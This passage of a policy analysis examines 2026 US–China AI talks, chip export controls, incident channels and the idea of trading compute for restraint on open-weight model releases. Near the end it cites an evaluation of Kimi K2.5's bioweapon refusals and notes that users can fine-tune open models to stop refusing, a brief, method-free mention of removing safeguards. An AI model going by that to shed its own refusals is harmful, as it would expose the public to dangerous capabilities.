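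In July, officials were planning a separate AI dialogue for September. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that China wanted technical rather than political discussions, which would have been a change from 2024. But when the officials met in New York on 20 September, they discussed AI during trade talks. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Bessent and Greer represented the United States. The same people were therefore responsible for tariffs, minerals and AI safety.

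| Meeting | Published result on AI | Open weights | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start a government dialogue | Reportedly planned as a topic, unconfirmed | Contradictory statements by Trump |
| New York, 20 September | American proposal for an incident alert system | None reported | None reported |
| Washington, 24–26 September | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | None reported | None reported |
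| Shenzhen, 19 November | Promise of more cooperation; unwritten understanding on military AI | None reported | Absent from Trump's opening remarks and China's account |

According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House account of the September summit doesn't define what counts as an incident. It is therefore unclear whether either government would have to use the incident channel if a Chinese company published a model that was very good at hacking. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He might see a rule on releases agreed with Beijing as the start of that drift.

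Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent planned to talk with He Lifeng about safety protocols, testing standards and an emergency line, according to the Los Angeles Times. American officials told the newspaper that export controls were not up for negotiation. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security predicted that the Chinese would raise them anyway. In a speech that month, Bessent discussed testing models before release, which is part of what a release rule would need, but he did not propose that anyone withhold a model.

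In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the United States would continue to restrict advanced chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two sides have not explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military AI.

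The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The German-language article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, lists trade, AI regulation and Taiwan as topics. AI regulation could include open weights, but as of early December there were no reports that it does, or that either government has proposed the exchange.

### Would chips spoil the safety talks?

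Supporters of separation often cite the 2024 talks in Geneva, where American technical experts wanted to discuss extreme risks and Chinese diplomats raised export controls. Critics quoted in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use new talks in the same way. The Geneva talks show that the Chinese may bring up chips even when the Americans want to discuss only safety. But Washington wasn't offering chips there, so the talks are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer.

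Events in November 2026 provide some evidence that tightening the controls doesn't end cooperation. The Commerce Department announced its new rule three days before the presidents met, but they still met and promised to cooperate more on AI. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule violated the leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended its pause on mineral export curbs. This supports McGuire's view that Washington can restrict chips and talk about safety at the same time. Triolo, the consultant, thinks a strategy that publicly blames China's progress on theft and loopholes will make technical talks harder, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. He may also be right, since the talks have continued without producing any limit on a model.

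Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gives a better reason for caution in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. He recalls that China suspended military, police and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the spy balloon crisis of 2023, the Chinese military did not put through a call from the American defence secretary. If one agreement covered chips, releases and AI emergencies, a quarrel over a late licence could shut down the emergency line. The governments could avoid this by keeping the line out of any exchange.

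Kimmel also asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for the talks. The seven former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair open-source software. The six people from unofficial safety dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is tiny and came mostly from Kimmel's own contacts, but the more pessimistic group had experience negotiating with China.

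### What Washington could offer without chips

Talks that involved no trade have produced the nuclear understanding of 2024, the incident channel and the statement on military AI, none of which required either country to give up much. Chinese companies would lose money and users by holding back open weights, so restraint would be harder to achieve through such talks.

Beijing's own fears may be enough to make it restrict the release of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. For models that could help with hacking, Washington would probably have to offer something in return, but it could offer restraint of its own instead of chips. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* that American officials already use export controls to decide which American models the public can use. In July, officials still limited Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved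 American users. Washington can therefore point to a dangerous model that it has kept from the public, although Beijing may answer that the United States kept the model for its own use.

American officials could also offer access to American customers. According to Quartz, they were considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They could exempt models that had passed agreed tests, which would reward companies such as Z.ai that sell through American clouds. The exemption would not reduce the United States' lead in computing power. It would be less valuable to a company that had to withhold its best model, unless American customers could still use a hosted version.

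A more direct way to reduce the harm would be to give Chinese defenders access to strong American models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets about 150 organisations in 15 countries use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. None is Chinese, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. Trump said in September that he was "not looking to open it up".

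### The alternatives compared

| Approach | Main cost | Checking | Likely effect on dangerous open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute for release restraint | The United States loses some of its lead; China loses releases | Easy for public uploads, hard for secret tests and private copies | Potentially large, while the deal lasts |
| Parallel safety work | Staff time, and some risk of revealing secrets | Neither side owes anything that needs checking | Small at first, larger if Beijing becomes more worried |
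| Shared standards for open models | Developers in both countries must meet them | Anyone can test a published model, but too late to recall it | Moderate, if the standards apply before release |
| Tighter chip controls | Lost sales and possible retaliation | American export enforcement | Later releases of every kind, with no promise |

Loke and Casper's proposal for shared standards requires the least from politicians. A working group of technical experts would meet regularly to compare concerns and write standards for high-risk open models, and could later discuss red lines. They want both governments to keep tit-for-tat bargaining out of it. The group could already discuss an evaluation, cited in Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models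 do. Since users can train a model to stop refusing, the group would also have to test what models can do without refusals.

Agreed tests would also help negotiators who wanted an exchange later. The technical group could develop the tests without discussing chips, and trade officials could decide separately what a rule based on them was worth. This separation would partly satisfy Kimmel, who wants export controls to stay in economic channels, and MacCarthy and Schonander, who say any dialogue on export controls should proceed separately. It would not satisfy Sheehan, since China would still be taking safety measures in return for chips. Chinese testers might also start to skew their results once they knew chips depended on them.

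In the trade talks, Washington would have to weigh a promise about open weights against everything else it wants from Beijing. Beijing already treats the chip controls as part of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, and China's suspended controls on rare earths are due to return on the same day. American factories need those metals now, whereas keeping a model unpublished guards against an attack that may never happen. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, are also expected to push for stricter chip controls, according to an analyst in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A president who could get only one chip concession past them might well prefer to trade it for rare earths.
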